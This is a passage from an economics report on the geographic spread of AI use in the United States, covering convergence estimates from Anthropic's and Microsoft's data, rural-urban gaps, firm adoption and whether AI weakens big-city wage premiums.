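Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, ln(index now) = β × ln(index three months ago), so Anthropic could estimate β by fitting a line to the states' data. This is another form of the growth test from the start of the report. If β is below 1, use is growing faster in states with low use than in states with high use.

The first estimate of β was 0.77. At that rate, a state with twice its expected use falls to 2^0.77 = 1.71 times its expected use after one quarter, 1.28 after a year and 1.09 after two years. A state that starts at half its expected use rises to 0.78 after one year and 0.92 after two. The gap halves in about eight months, whereas gaps in state incomes took almost 40 years to halve in the century before 1980.

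### How measurement error can look like catch-up

Sampling error can produce the same pattern. Anthropic measures each state's use from a sample of conversations, so it overestimates use in some states and underestimates it in others. Suppose two states both have a true index of 1, but the August sample puts one at 1.2 and the other at 0.8. The November sample will probably put both closer to 1, and they will seem to have converged although nothing changed. If sampling error made up 23 percent of the variation between states in August, the estimate would be 0.77 even if no state had caught up.

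Noise probably doesn't fully explain the apparent catch-up. Small states should have the noisiest figures, yet β barely changed, to 0.76, when Anthropic gave more weight to states with larger workforces. Anthropic also replaced each state's measured August index with a prediction based on its mix of occupations, which luck in the sample cannot affect. This raised β to 0.89, or 0.86 with more weight on large states. These estimates are less precise. By the usual statistical standards, neither rules out a β of 1, which would mean no catch-up, though 0.89 does by a more lenient standard.

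If 77 percent of the gap between states remains after each quarter, 90 percent of it closes in a little over two years. If 89 percent remains, that takes about five years. Anthropic therefore estimated that states would reach equal use in two to five years. In March 2026, using data from February, it revised the estimate to five years if large states count for more and nine if all states count equally. The top five states' share of use per person had kept falling, from 30 percent in August to 24 percent in February, but more slowly than before. This could mean that part of the early convergence was noise or that convergence really slowed. Anthropic did not update the estimate in the June 2026 edition of its index, so the March revision is still the latest.

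The table applies the model to a state that starts at an index of 2. With the value of 0.94, 90 percent of the gap closes in about nine years.

| β per quarter | Basis | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | First estimate | 1.28 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 0.89 | Corrected for noise | 1.54 | 1.31 | 1.07 |
| 0.94 | Slow end of the March revision | 1.72 | 1.53 | 1.22 |
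| 0.99 | Anthropic's benchmark for 20th-century technologies | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.76 |

The model also assumes that all states end up at the same level, which is doubtful. In Anthropic's data, a state whose workforce has a 1 percent higher share of computer and mathematical workers has 0.36 percent more Claude use per person. If that link lasted, a state with twice the share of such workers would keep using Claude about 28 percent more per person.

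Some of the catch-up may arise because Anthropic's state figures cover Claude.ai, its consumer service, but not the programming interface that developers use. Programmers have been moving their work to the interface. Between August and February, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 percent on the interface. States with many programmers could therefore seem to lose their lead even if their programmers were using Claude more. The February sample also overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. All these figures cover only one company's product, whose users are more technical than AI users in general.

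### Cities and the countryside

A much broader Microsoft study, *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026), estimated the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each American county who actively use an AI service, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot. The share was 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties, about 22 percent in "micropolitan" counties (those with towns of roughly 5,000 to 50,000 people) and 16.2 percent in rural counties.

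AI use was highest in college towns. Nearly three-quarters of residents use AI in Williamsburg, Virginia, and each of the top 15 counties has a college or university, according to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026). AI use averaged 28.6 percent in counties with many people aged 18 to 24, compared with 20.3 percent in other counties, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*.

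Among the largest metropolitan areas, Washington ranked first in AI use at almost 40 percent and Pittsburgh last at just over 25. Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta also ranked high, so heavy use is not limited to places that build technology. The leading states were Maryland (36.3 percent), Utah and Texas, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). The lowest group included Mississippi and West Virginia, which are poor, and Vermont and Maine, which are not especially poor but have older and more rural populations. AI use therefore only partly matches income.

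Age, jobs and town size explain much of the urban-rural gap in AI use, but attitudes may matter too. Axios reports that more than half of urban respondents, but less than 40 percent of rural ones, thought AI was likely to act in the public interest. If distrust contributes to the gap, faster internet alone will not close it.

The national rate rose three percentage points between the end of 2025 and the May report, from about 28 to 31.3 percent. It reached 33.0 percent in the second quarter, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If rural use rose by as many percentage points each quarter as the national rate did, rural counties would take about one and a half to two and a half years to reach the level metropolitan counties have already reached. The lag would be longer if rural use rose more slowly, as use often does early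 on in places that adopt late.

### How Microsoft estimates use in small counties

The raw data come from computers, mostly desktops and laptops, that report anonymous usage to Microsoft. For each county, Misra and colleagues started from the share of regular Microsoft users who also used a major AI service. In a county with few such users, that share is too noisy to trust, so they used a Bayesian model, which combines a county's own data with what other places suggest its rate should be. In simplified form:

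estimate = w × county's own rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate

The model predicts a county's AI use from neighboring counties, the state, the age of the population and whether the county is metropolitan, micropolitan or rural. The estimate averages this prediction with the county's own data, which get a weight w that rises with the amount of data. If the model predicts 30 percent for a large county whose own data show 40 percent, a weight of 0.95 gives an estimate of 39.5 percent. If the model predicts 16 percent for a rural county whose data show 30 percent, a weight of 0.1 gives 17.4 percent. The rural county may really have many more users than its neighbors, but the estimate barely reflects it.

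The main weakness of the county figures is that they rely partly on assumptions, especially for small counties. The estimate for Harding County in New Mexico, which has 635 people, depends almost entirely on its neighbors, its age mix and its rural classification. For 268 of the 3,143 counties, most of them small, Misra and colleagues replaced the model's estimate with a simpler one based on age and state. They also adjusted every county's estimate for internet access and computer ownership, so part of the rural shortfall comes from an assumption about how access affects use.

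The average for all rural counties is more reliable than the figure for any one of them, because the model uses the rural counties with data to estimate how much lower rural use is. But those counties may not be typical of the rest. Misra and colleagues tested the method by removing one state at a time and predicting its counties from national patterns. The predictions differed from the full estimates by 2 points on average, which is small next to a gap of 16.7 points. However, the test covered only the 1,602 counties with more than 10,000 regular users, and it compared the model's estimates only with each other, since nobody has an independent count of AI users by county.

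### How states can converge while counties do not

The fast convergence Anthropic reports and the wide gap Microsoft reports can both be true. If two states each have 80 percent of their people in cities, and city residents in both are always twice as likely to use AI as rural residents, the states' overall rates of AI use can converge while the gap between city and rural residents persists.

| Share of people using AI | Leading state | Lagging state | Ratio between states |
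|---|---|---|---|
| Early: cities | 30% | 15% | |
| Early: rural areas | 15% | 7.5% | |
| **Early: whole state** | **27%** | **13.5%** | **2.0** |
| Later: cities | 40% | 36% | |
| Later: rural areas | 20% | 18% | |
| **Later: whole state** | **36%** | **32.4%** | **1.1** |

AI use in the states has almost converged, mostly because cities in the lagging state caught up. The gap between city and countryside is as large as before in relative terms and has grown in percentage points.

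Doubling rural use would hardly change most state averages, because rural counties have too few people. The national usage rate of 31.3 percent is only 1.6 points below the metropolitan rate, which implies that micropolitan and rural counties together hold no more than about a seventh of working-age people.

In Minnesota, 28.4 percent of working-age people in metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 13.1 percent in rural counties, according to the same Microsoft data (Axios, 2026). The state ranks 38th overall, but higher use in Minneapolis and Saint Paul alone could raise it to the national average.

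Microsoft has published county estimates only once, so they cannot be used to tell whether the rural gap is growing or shrinking. But they show that state averages are a poor measure of whether rural areas are catching up.

### Use by firms

Much of AI's effect on wages should come from firms, and large firms use AI more. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 19.8 percent of American businesses in early May 2026 had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 37 percent of those with at least 250 employees. Between December and May, the share using AI rose among firms with at least 20 employees, but not significantly among smaller ones.

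Much of the jump in these figures from late 2025, when about 10 percent of firms reported using AI, came from a change to the survey. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function, which includes marketing and bookkeeping.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but because large firms employ many people, those firms had 32 percent of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, those using AI had 60 to 70 percent of workers. These industries are concentrated in big cities. In agriculture, construction, transportation, and lodging and food service, fewer than 10 percent of businesses used AI, according to *AI adoption in business grows steadily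 but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, Minneapolis Fed, 2026).

Differences in firm size can produce a gap in AI use even if rural and urban firms of the same size are equally likely to use AI. Garcia Luna reports that 30 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 17 percent of those with fewer than 20. If 60 percent of a city's workers were in the larger firms and the rest in the smaller ones, about 25 percent would work for a firm that used AI. In a rural region with only 30 percent of workers in the larger firms, the share would be 21 percent. This 4-point gap is much smaller than Microsoft's, so firm size is not the main reason for lower rural use.

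According to a summary from the National Academies, the Census survey publishes results for states and the 25 largest metropolitan areas. It does not measure rural areas separately. The state figures are also noisy, so a state's position in any one ranking means little. Voronoi's *Mapped AI Usage by US Businesses in 2026* ranks Colorado first at 23.2 percent and West Virginia last at 10.8 percent. LendingTree, a loan marketplace, used data from the same survey and ranked Delaware first at 33.5 percent and Vermont last at 9.3 percent. In Minnesota, 20 percent of businesses used AI, about the national rate, but the state's residents ranked 38th in Microsoft's estimates.

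The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Firms in Focus* (2026), a fall 2025 survey of businesses with fewer than 500 employees, is a better source on rural firms. About 33 percent of rural respondents (216 of 648) used AI, compared with 44 percent of urban ones (2,015 of 4,600). These shares are not weighted to be nationally representative. The survey also counted AI features in software that firms already had, which Microsoft's estimates may miss. The rural share was about three-quarters of the urban share, so the rural gap seems to be smaller among businesses than among individuals. About 46 percent of rural firms had no plans to use AI, compared with 34 percent of urban ones. The most common reason firms gave for having no plans was that AI did not apply to their business.

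Remote work may also affect where firms adopt AI. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found that firms adopted more generative AI in metropolitan areas where more of their staff worked remotely, and that this held between offices of the same firm. If remote work is the cause, regions where most jobs must be done in person will adopt AI later. The study also found that the share of hiring for generative AI skills was distinctly higher in San Jose, San Francisco and Seattle than in other large metropolitan areas. These cities stand out less in Microsoft's figures for everyday AI use.

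### How long earlier technologies took

People in the United States are taking up AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which compares surveys taken the same number of years after each technology's first mass-market product. But earlier technologies spread slowly across regions. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (2024), Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues identified 1,286 technologies that appeared in patents from 1976 onward, such as cloud computing and smartphones. They then searched 51 million job ads from 2010 to 2019 for these technologies and measured how unevenly the ads that mentioned them were spread over 917 urban areas.

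On average, this unevenness fell by 18.5 percent in the first decade after a technology emerged. At that rate, jobs that involve the technology would take 54 years to spread evenly across the country, or 82 years by another version of the estimate. Both numbers are extrapolations, because few of the technologies were more than 30 years old.

Anthropic compared its first estimate with the work of Kalyani and colleagues and concluded that Claude was spreading about ten times as fast as important technologies of the twentieth century. But the two estimates measure different things. Anthropic counts conversations, which a person in any town can start in a minute. Kalyani and colleagues count job ads that mention a technology, which employers write only when they need someone to build it or work with it. Nearly everyone had a smartphone long before job ads that mention smartphones were evenly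 spread. Counting job ads can also miss a technology so common that employers no longer mention it.

Ads for jobs that used a technology spread across regions about two and a half times as fast as ads for jobs that developed or produced it. Low-skilled jobs also spread faster than high-skilled ones. The places that pioneered a technology kept a disproportionately large share of the related jobs for about 34 years, and of the high-skilled ones for about 45 years. AI use could therefore even out between regions within a decade while the best-paid AI work stays where it started.

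### Europe and China

There is much less evidence on regional use outside the United States. Microsoft estimates, as reported by IT之家, that close to 50 percent of working-age people in Ireland, France and Norway used AI in the second quarter of 2026, well above the American rate. South Korea's rate rose from 37.1 to 40.6 percent in a quarter, the largest percentage-point gain of any economy. These national averages do not show whether Paris is far ahead of rural France, or Seoul far ahead of South Jeolla. But in a country where half of all people use AI, the lagging regions cannot be both very populous and very far behind.

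For China, researchers have measured where companies invent AI and where people do work that AI could affect, but neither measures where people use it. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026), which applies Kalyani and colleagues' method to AI patents, reports that AI patenting has spread rapidly across Chinese cities since 2010. AI patenting was already more dispersed in the United States, but its spread there leveled off after the mid-2000s. In both countries, AI patents were more concentrated than other patents. If use follows invention, Chinese regions are still catching up.

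In a study of Beijing, He and colleagues found that work exposed to generative AI spread outward from the center between 2018 and 2024 but had not reached the outer suburban counties. They suggest that weaker digital infrastructure held it back, but the reason may be that those counties have few office jobs.

### Experienced users get more from AI

Even when two regions have the same share of users, they may not gain equally. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as rated by Claude. Experienced users bring different work, so Anthropic also compared people doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a company, and the advantage fell to about 3 points. After further adjustments for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation,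 it was 4 points.

This could mean that people get better at using AI with practice, which would give regions that started early a lead that new subscriptions alone could not remove. But early users may have been more skilled to begin with, and people who got little from Claude may have stopped using it, leaving mostly satisfied users in the experienced group. So the effect of practice is probably smaller than 4 points.

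Experience with AI would also make little difference between regions. Suppose that 60 percent of users in a technology hub have at least six months' experience, compared with 30 percent in a rural region. If experienced users' success rate is 4 percentage points higher, the hub's average would be 1.2 points higher, and newcomers would themselves become experienced users in six months.

What people use AI for may matter more than how much they use it. Experienced users were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and 44 percent of the newest users' conversations were personal, against 38 percent among people who had signed up a year earlier. If a region adopts AI late, its people may at first use it for personal tasks such as checking sports scores and planning meals. Use per person could then even out across states before the economic benefits do. In the Census working paper,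 firms that used AI in more parts of the business performed better commercially, but more than half of adopters used it in three functions or fewer. The better performance may not come from AI, since successful firms may have more money to spend on it. Still, the advanced internet also brought economic gains mainly to a few well-equipped places, although nearly every large workplace was online.

How much a lag in AI use widens income gaps depends on how much AI helps the people who use it. If each user became 5 percent more productive, Microsoft's figures would imply a gain of about 1.6 percent in metropolitan counties and 0.8 percent in rural ones, so metropolitan incomes would rise by less than 1 percent relative to rural ones. If better AI agents raised each user's productivity by 30 percent, and 70 percent of city residents and 55 percent of rural residents used them, city incomes would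 rise by almost 4 percent relative to rural ones, even though the difference in use would be slightly smaller than today's. Rural regions could therefore catch up in AI use and still fall further behind in income for a time, if AI improves faster than its use spreads.

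## Whether AI weakens the economic advantages of big cities

Even if people in every region used AI equally well, workers in big cities would still have more employers, colleagues and suppliers nearby. People disagree about how much that advantage will be worth once AI is in common use. Some expect work to spread out, because AI can give anyone the expertise that people used to get from colleagues. Others think AI will instead raise the output of the experts who already live close together in a few cities.

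### Three reasons why city size pays

AI could affect each of the three sources of agglomeration: shared suppliers, matching and learning.

A city with two hundred biotech firms can support several patent lawyers, as well as laboratories and equipment repairers that the firms share, while a region with two small firms cannot keep one patent lawyer busy. AI could replace some suppliers of information. For example, a remote firm could use it to get a first draft of a patent application without a local specialist, but the firm would still need a technician to repair its machines.

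Big cities improve matching because they have more employers. A specialist there can find a job that suits her and later change to a better one without moving house. *Working from home, productivity and the spatial diffusion of urban wage premiums* (Eliasson 2025) tracks 1.8 million Swedish workers from 2016 to 2023. Among people in skilled jobs suited to working from home, changing employers in central Stockholm raised earnings by about 1 percent more than doing so in a small city, town or rural area. AI cannot add employers to a small town, but it could make remote hiring easier for jobs that people can do remotely.

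The third source is learning from others in the same trade. The economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that where a trade clusters, its secrets are "as it were in the air." If people learn more in big cities, their wages should grow faster there, and Eliasson finds this pattern among people in skilled, remote-friendly jobs. Those who start work in central Stockholm earn about 4 percent more at first than if they had started in a small city, town or rural area, and about 24 percent more after ten years.

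Workers may learn very little from the city itself, however. *There's Nothing in the Air* (Adenbaum, Babalievsky and Jungerman, 2025) uses French employment records from 2014 and 2015 on about 15 million workers. Hourly wages grew by an extra €0.17 a year in commuting areas with twice the population. In comparisons of workers with similar employers and coworkers, about 79 percent of that extra growth disappeared, and 94 percent did among people who stayed in the same job. Workers seem to gain from better firms and skilled people on their own team, but hardly at all from the rest of the city.

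Big cities may still matter, because good firms may locate there to be near one another. But the French result implies that AI would have to replace skilled teams and good employers. A chatbot would give a small-town worker plenty of general knowledge but neither of these.

### What one point of the wage premium is worth

Economists summarize all three sources with one formula:

average wage = A × population^β

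Here β is the wage-size elasticity and A is the same for every city, so a city ten times as large as another pays wages 10^β times as high.

| β | Extra pay in a city 10 times as large | Extra pay in a city 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 15% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 26% |
| 0.04 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.03 | 7% | 15% |

Metropolitan New York has roughly a hundred times as many people as Saginaw, Michigan. If β fell from 0.05 to 0.04, pay in New York would fall by about 4.5 percent relative to pay in Saginaw. That is probably a larger change than differences in exposure alone would cause, but it is small compared with the existing gap, because New York's income per person is more than double Saginaw's.

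One 2026 forecast is that β for output per person will fall by at least 0.01 between 2025 and 2035. Most estimates of β lie between 0.05 and 0.10, so a fall of 0.01 would remove a tenth to a fifth of the premium.

### Expertise without an expert nearby

AI might spread economic activity beyond big cities because it can answer questions itself. Earlier technologies such as the telephone and email connect people, so someone who knows the answer still has to be at the other end, and many of those people work in big cities.

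The best-known evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied about 5,000 support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices, but hardly at all among the most experienced agents. The economists think the assistant had learned the experienced agents' methods and passed them on to beginners. Beginners would otherwise have learned those methods slowly from skilled coworkers.

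If AI did the same in many occupations, it could have a large effect on regional gaps. Suppose an accountant's pay grows by 4 percent a year in the toy country's Capital, because she learns from strong colleagues, and by 2 percent a year in Upland. After ten years, the accountant in Capital earns 21 percent more than one who started on the same pay in Upland. If AI helped the Upland accountant learn faster and her pay grew by 3 percent a year, the gap after ten years would be 10 percent. The change would take a long time to appear in regional averages. After three years, the gap would be 3 percent instead of 6, and only for people at the start of their careers.

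The customer-support result may not apply to competition between regions, because the assistant spread knowledge within one company. A rival in a small town can subscribe to a general AI model but cannot buy a system that has learned from another firm's best staff. If the most useful AI systems depend on a firm's own records and experts, firms in big cities could end up with better ones.

AI also passes on some kinds of knowledge better than others. The payroll study of young American workers found larger job losses in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in manuals and textbooks, according to Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*. Experienced workers did better in jobs that depend on practical knowledge. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people could get by reading, learning that requires a mentor would keep its value, and so would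 the cities where mentors work.

If city firms hire fewer beginners, fewer young people will move from poorer regions to learn a profession. The regional gap might then narrow because talented people stayed home, but they would be worse off than if they had moved and found a good job.

### Why experts might cluster even more

Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Schwartzman (2026), in *Cognitive Hubs and Spatial Redistribution*, studied occupations that involve complex mental work, such as management, law, medicine, software and research. They found that the larger the share of these skilled workers in an American city, the more they earn relative to everyone else there. If skilled workers had no effect on one another, their relative pay would be lower in cities with more of them, because each additional lawyer or programmer would be worth a little less to employers. The economists conclude that skilled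 workers make one another more productive.

The estimated effects of a city's size and mix of workers on productivity are large. In an earlier draft, Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Schwartzman (2020) compared Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where 36 percent of workers do complex mental work, with Austin, where 42 percent do. They estimated that this difference makes skilled workers about 6 percent more productive in Austin and other workers about 3 percent less. Rochester, New York, has more than twice as many workers as Trenton, New Jersey, and they estimated that this makes both kinds of worker about 11 percent more productive in Rochester. Skilled people may move to cities that are already productive, so the economists predicted each city's workforce from historical facts, such as its population a century ago and whether it had a land-grant college (a kind of public university). These facts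 predict today's workforce only weakly, so the effects could be noticeably larger or smaller.

When Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues removed these effects from their model, skilled workers earned relatively less where there were more of them. Roughly the same should happen if AI fully replaced learning from skilled people nearby, and it would reverse one of the main reasons rich American cities have pulled ahead.

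More clustering need not harm poorer regions. In the model, everyone could gain if skilled workers concentrated further in the largest cities while other workers moved to smaller cities, expanding the industries in which those cities already do well. But the government would have to tax skilled workers and make large payments to the others. Without those payments, most of the gain would go to skilled workers and the cities where they live.

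Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) examined 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications and found that teams spread across different places were consistently less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place. AI may be good at passing on existing knowledge while new ideas still come more often from people who meet. Few people work in research, even in San Francisco, so this advantage of meeting in person would preserve only part of the big-city premium. It could still matter a great deal for the regional gap if breakthroughs lead to new companies and very high incomes. The study covers teams that used email and video calls, so it does not show how well distant colleagues would do with today's AI.

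AI could also increase what the best specialists can do. Cowen, in *How will AI affect cities and travel?*, quotes Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, who expects AI to greatly strengthen the "superstar effect," in which the best performers take a growing share of a market. Clark thinks that cities that specialize, such as Chicago in high-frequency trading or New York in some kinds of finance, will keep gaining from having so many professionals close together. He offers no data for this forecast.

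AI could plausibly move work toward big cities by letting their top experts serve more clients. For example, a leading tax lawyer in Capital might take 20 cases a year and turn away 40 from clients in Upland, who then hire local lawyers. If AI did the research and drafting, she could take all 60, and Upland's lawyers would lose 40 cases. But the same tools might also let Upland's lawyers handle cases that they used to send to Capital. Work moves toward Capital if the main limit was the expert's time, and toward Upland if it was what local lawyers knew. In customer support, the limit was what beginners knew. In surgery, trading or high-stakes litigation, where clients pay for the best person, it is more likely to be the expert's time.

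Some evidence suggests that software already favors big cities. In *Intangible capital and agglomeration economies*, Leknes, Rattso and Stokke (2025) found that wages rise strongly with city size in industries that invest heavily in software and databases. They also found that the tendency of unusually able people to work in large cities comes mostly from workers in industries rich in intangible assets, such as software, data and know-how. If AI makes more industries depend on software and data, more of them could come to favor big cities. However, posted wages in Beijing's richest business districts fell after ChatGPT's release. This does not look like a superstar boom, although job ads are probably a poor guide to what star specialists earn.

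### What remote work has shown so far

The pandemic offers a partial test of both views because it suddenly reduced contact between colleagues. Many workers in some occupations, such as computing and finance, began working from home, while those in others, such as food service, could not. *The Effect of Working from Home on the Agglomeration Economies of Cities* (Liu and Su, 2023) uses American job ads from January 2018 to May 2023 to measure how much wages rose with the number of people in the same occupation in the same metropolitan area.

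In the occupations that shifted most to working from home, the pay advantage of a local job market ten times as large fell from about 10 percent before the pandemic to 7 percent afterward, as β fell from 0.042 to 0.031. In the occupations that shifted least, β barely changed, from 0.0174 to 0.0167.

The fall could have had two causes. Firms in big cities could now hire people who lived elsewhere, and a larger supply of workers would hold down pay. Or those firms could have become less productive because their staff met less often. Under the first explanation, jobs counted at the employer's address should have moved toward big cities, and under the second, away from them. Liu and Su found that they moved away. The big-city premium also shrank for skills that involve dealing with people, such as communication, customer support and building relationships, which fits the second explanation too.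 But it also shrank for IT skills, which fits the first explanation better, so both causes probably played a part.

In Sweden, the pay premium rose instead. Eliasson compared the same people's pay when they worked in different places. After the pandemic began, the premium for working in central Stockholm rose by 1.9 percentage points for people in on-site jobs and by 3.4 points for people in remote-friendly ones. Central Stockholm's share of jobs also grew, from 20.6 percent in 2019 to 21.4 percent in 2023.

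Part of the disagreement may come from the data. Liu and Su used advertised pay for new jobs, while Eliasson used the yearly earnings of Swedish-born employees outside the public sector. Eliasson suggests that hybrid work may do little harm to learning if people save their office days for meetings, and that remote work may improve matching because firms in big cities can choose from more applicants. But hybrid work, with one or two days a week at home, is now the most common arrangement in both countries, so it does not explain why their premiums moved in opposite directions.

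The American result helps in judging the forecast that β will fall by a point or more by 2035. Remote work lowered β by about 1.1 points in the occupations it changed most, but by only 0.6 points across all jobs, from 0.0276 to 0.0212. To lower β by a full point across the economy, AI would have to weaken big cities' advantages more than the sudden move to remote work did. That could happen over ten years, since AI can supply knowledge that two beginners on a video call both lack.

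Remote work can also narrow the regional income gap even if the premium does not fall. A programmer who lives in Upland and works for a company in Capital adds to Capital's output but to Upland's income. If 2 percent of Upland's people earned $50,000 remotely instead of $32,000, Upland's income per person would rise by 1.1 percent. Eliasson expects Stockholm's wage premium to spread to smaller places in this way. That would narrow the gap in income but widen the gap in output per person.

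There is less evidence on how remote work and AI act together. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) models how fast AI agents will affect jobs in different American metropolitan areas. It assumes that AI affects remote workers at the pace of their employer's area rather than their own. In its projections for 2027, allowing for remote work lowers the exposure of finance jobs by 16.8 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area, where AI spreads fastest, because many remote workers there have employers in slower areas. It raises exposure by 9.2 percent in New York. Fast and slow areas therefore become more alike, but this follows largely from the model's assumptions and does not show that wages will converge. Evidence on actual use suggests a different effect, since firms have adopted more generative AI in the metropolitan areas where more of their staff work remotely.

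AI may also change how much people want to live in or near cities. Cowen suggests that it makes staying home more fun and a 35-minute drive into Washington less appealing. Self-driving cars could have the opposite effect. Glaeser (2026), in *Will New Transportation Technologies Increase Urban Density*, argues that people in large, dense areas spend more time traveling, so they gain most when travel time becomes less of a burden, unless traffic gets much worse. He expects larger changes in East Asia and the developing world than in Europe and the United States, where existing infrastructure and regulation would limit the effect.

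Even if firms in big cities keep their advantage, empty offices may reduce city governments' tax revenue. Knowledge at Wharton's *Cities Can't Afford to Fight the Last War*, an opinion article, argues that cities will never recover all the tax revenue that commuters brought, and that AI's effect on office jobs will add to the strain. Apartments yield much less tax than offices, and New York is giving up more than half a billion dollars over 37 years on a single office-to-apartment conversion.

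### Was the big-city premium already shrinking?

The forecast that β will fall relies partly on the claim that big cities' advantages were already weakening before AI arrived. Studies of the United States have produced conflicting results on this.

| Study | What it measures | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Eckert and colleagues | How average pay rises with density | Up from 0.063 in 1980 to 0.102 in 2015 |
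| Shutters and Applegate | How pay rises with size among metropolitan areas | Up until 2000, then roughly flat to 2020 |
| Shutters and Applegate | The same among towns of 10,000 to 50,000 people | Down since 1989 |
| Butts and colleagues | Urban pay compared with other pay, adjusted for who lives in cities | Down from 16% in 1950 to about 5% by 2010 |

In *The urban wage premium is disappearing in U.S. micropolitan areas*, Shutters and Applegate (2022) applied the wage formula to 926 urban areas. They found that wages still rise with population among large areas, but that this advantage is shrinking among small ones. Between 1990 and 2018, average inflation-adjusted pay in the information industry, which includes software and media, grew by 85 percent in metropolitan areas but only 15 percent in smaller towns. The smaller towns also lost 30 percent of their information jobs. Shutters and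 Applegate did not adjust for differences between residents of large and small places.

That adjustment is the main reason for the disagreement. *The Urban Wage Premium in Historical Perspective* (Butts, Jaworski and Kitchens, 2023) reports that urban workers earned over 35 percent more than others in 2010. Part of that gap may exist because able and ambitious people, who would earn more anywhere, choose cities. The census does not record ambition, so Butts and colleagues assumed that whatever draws such people to a city also draws people with traits it does record, such as a college degree. They therefore adjusted for the average traits of each city's population as well as each worker's own. The remaining premium was 7.7 percent in 1980 and about 5 percent in later decades. In their account, cities increasingly attracted people with high earning power while adding less to what any one person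 earned.

This method may understate the premium. If educated neighbors make a worker more productive, as Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found, adjusting for the city's share of graduates attributes that benefit to differences between workers rather than to the city. The true premium would then be higher than 5 percent and might not have fallen as fast. Studies that follow individuals when they move avoid this problem. *Changes in Urban Wages, Jobs, and Workers from 1958–2017* uses such records for the whole population of Norway and also finds a long decline in the premium.

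But for the regional gap, the total difference in pay matters, whether it comes from the city or from the people in it. In Sweden, pay in central Stockholm is about 30 percent higher than in rural areas. The difference falls to about 15 percent after adjusting for education, occupation and other traits, and to about 5 percent for the same person working in both places. If AI removed that last 5 percent and nobody moved, most of the gap would remain. But many talented Swedes live in Stockholm because they earn and learn more there, and if that stopped being true, over time some would leave and others would never come. The gap could then shrink by much more than 5 percentage points, but only as fast as people moved.

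The premium has also changed differently for workers with and without degrees. The economist David Autor found that it shrank by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2015 for Americans without a college degree. Butts and colleagues found that graduates still earn a higher premium than others. Big cities' wage advantage therefore came to depend more on graduates, who do much of the work that generative AI can now do.

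Graduates' pay advantage has begun to shrink across the United States. They earned about 87 percent more than other workers in 2022 and about 78 percent more in 2026 (a fall in the log wage gap from 0.626 to 0.575), according to Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). Wage growth slowed most in occupations with high exposure to AI. If 45 percent of workers in a big city have degrees, compared with 25 percent in a smaller region, the fall in graduates' pay advantage alone would narrow the wage gap between the two places by about 1 percent. If the city were ten times as large as the region, β would appear to fall by about 0.4 points, even though people still learned just as much from one another.

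### What data would settle the question

The most useful test would compare the same occupations in cities of different sizes before and after late 2022. If AI is replacing what people learn from those around them, β should fall more in occupations highly exposed to AI, and most of all among young workers, who have the most to learn. If AI is making top specialists more productive, β should rise among the highest earners in those occupations, even if it falls for typical workers. Because averages could obscure both effects, economists would need to estimate β at several points in the pay distribution.

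Remote work complicates this test because many of the occupations most exposed to AI also went remote in 2020. Liu and Su found that β had already fallen in those occupations by 2023, before AI could have had much effect. Economists could avoid this problem by studying workers whose jobs are exposed to AI but mostly on site, such as bank tellers. They would also have to follow the same people over time, as the Swedish and Norwegian studies do, to separate the effect of a city from changes in who lives there. The Swedish records end in 2023 and the Norwegian ones in 2017, too early to show the effects of AI agents.

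Recent US wage data show no sign that pay elsewhere is catching up with pay in metropolitan areas. The Upjohn Institute's *New Hires Quality Index ends year near all-time high* finds that the pay of newly hired workers has grown faster in metropolitan areas than elsewhere, particularly since 2022. The metropolitan index rose by 1.3 percent in the latest year, while new hires outside metropolitan areas can expect almost exactly what new hires there earned nine years earlier, after inflation. These figures do not separate AI from other causes, and because they group all metropolitan areas together, pay could still be evening out between large and small cities.

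Measuring a one-point change in β by 2035 will require using the same method at both dates. Shutters and Applegate found that adjusting wages for local prices lowers β among metropolitan areas by about 3.4 points. Switching from unadjusted to adjusted wages would therefore change β by more than three times the AI effect forecast for 2035.

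## Where the AI industry's own jobs and profits settle

Far fewer places make AI than use it. An accounting firm in Saginaw can use the same AI model as a bank in New York, but making the model is a separate business with its own jobs, investors and profits. Texas is one of the leading states for AI use in Microsoft's figures. Yet Texan companies raised $12.8 billion of venture capital (money invested in young companies in exchange for shares) in 2025, while Californian companies raised $191.2 billion, according to NVCA (2026), the venture capital trade association. That is about $400 per resident in Texas and $4,900 in California.

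### How few places make AI

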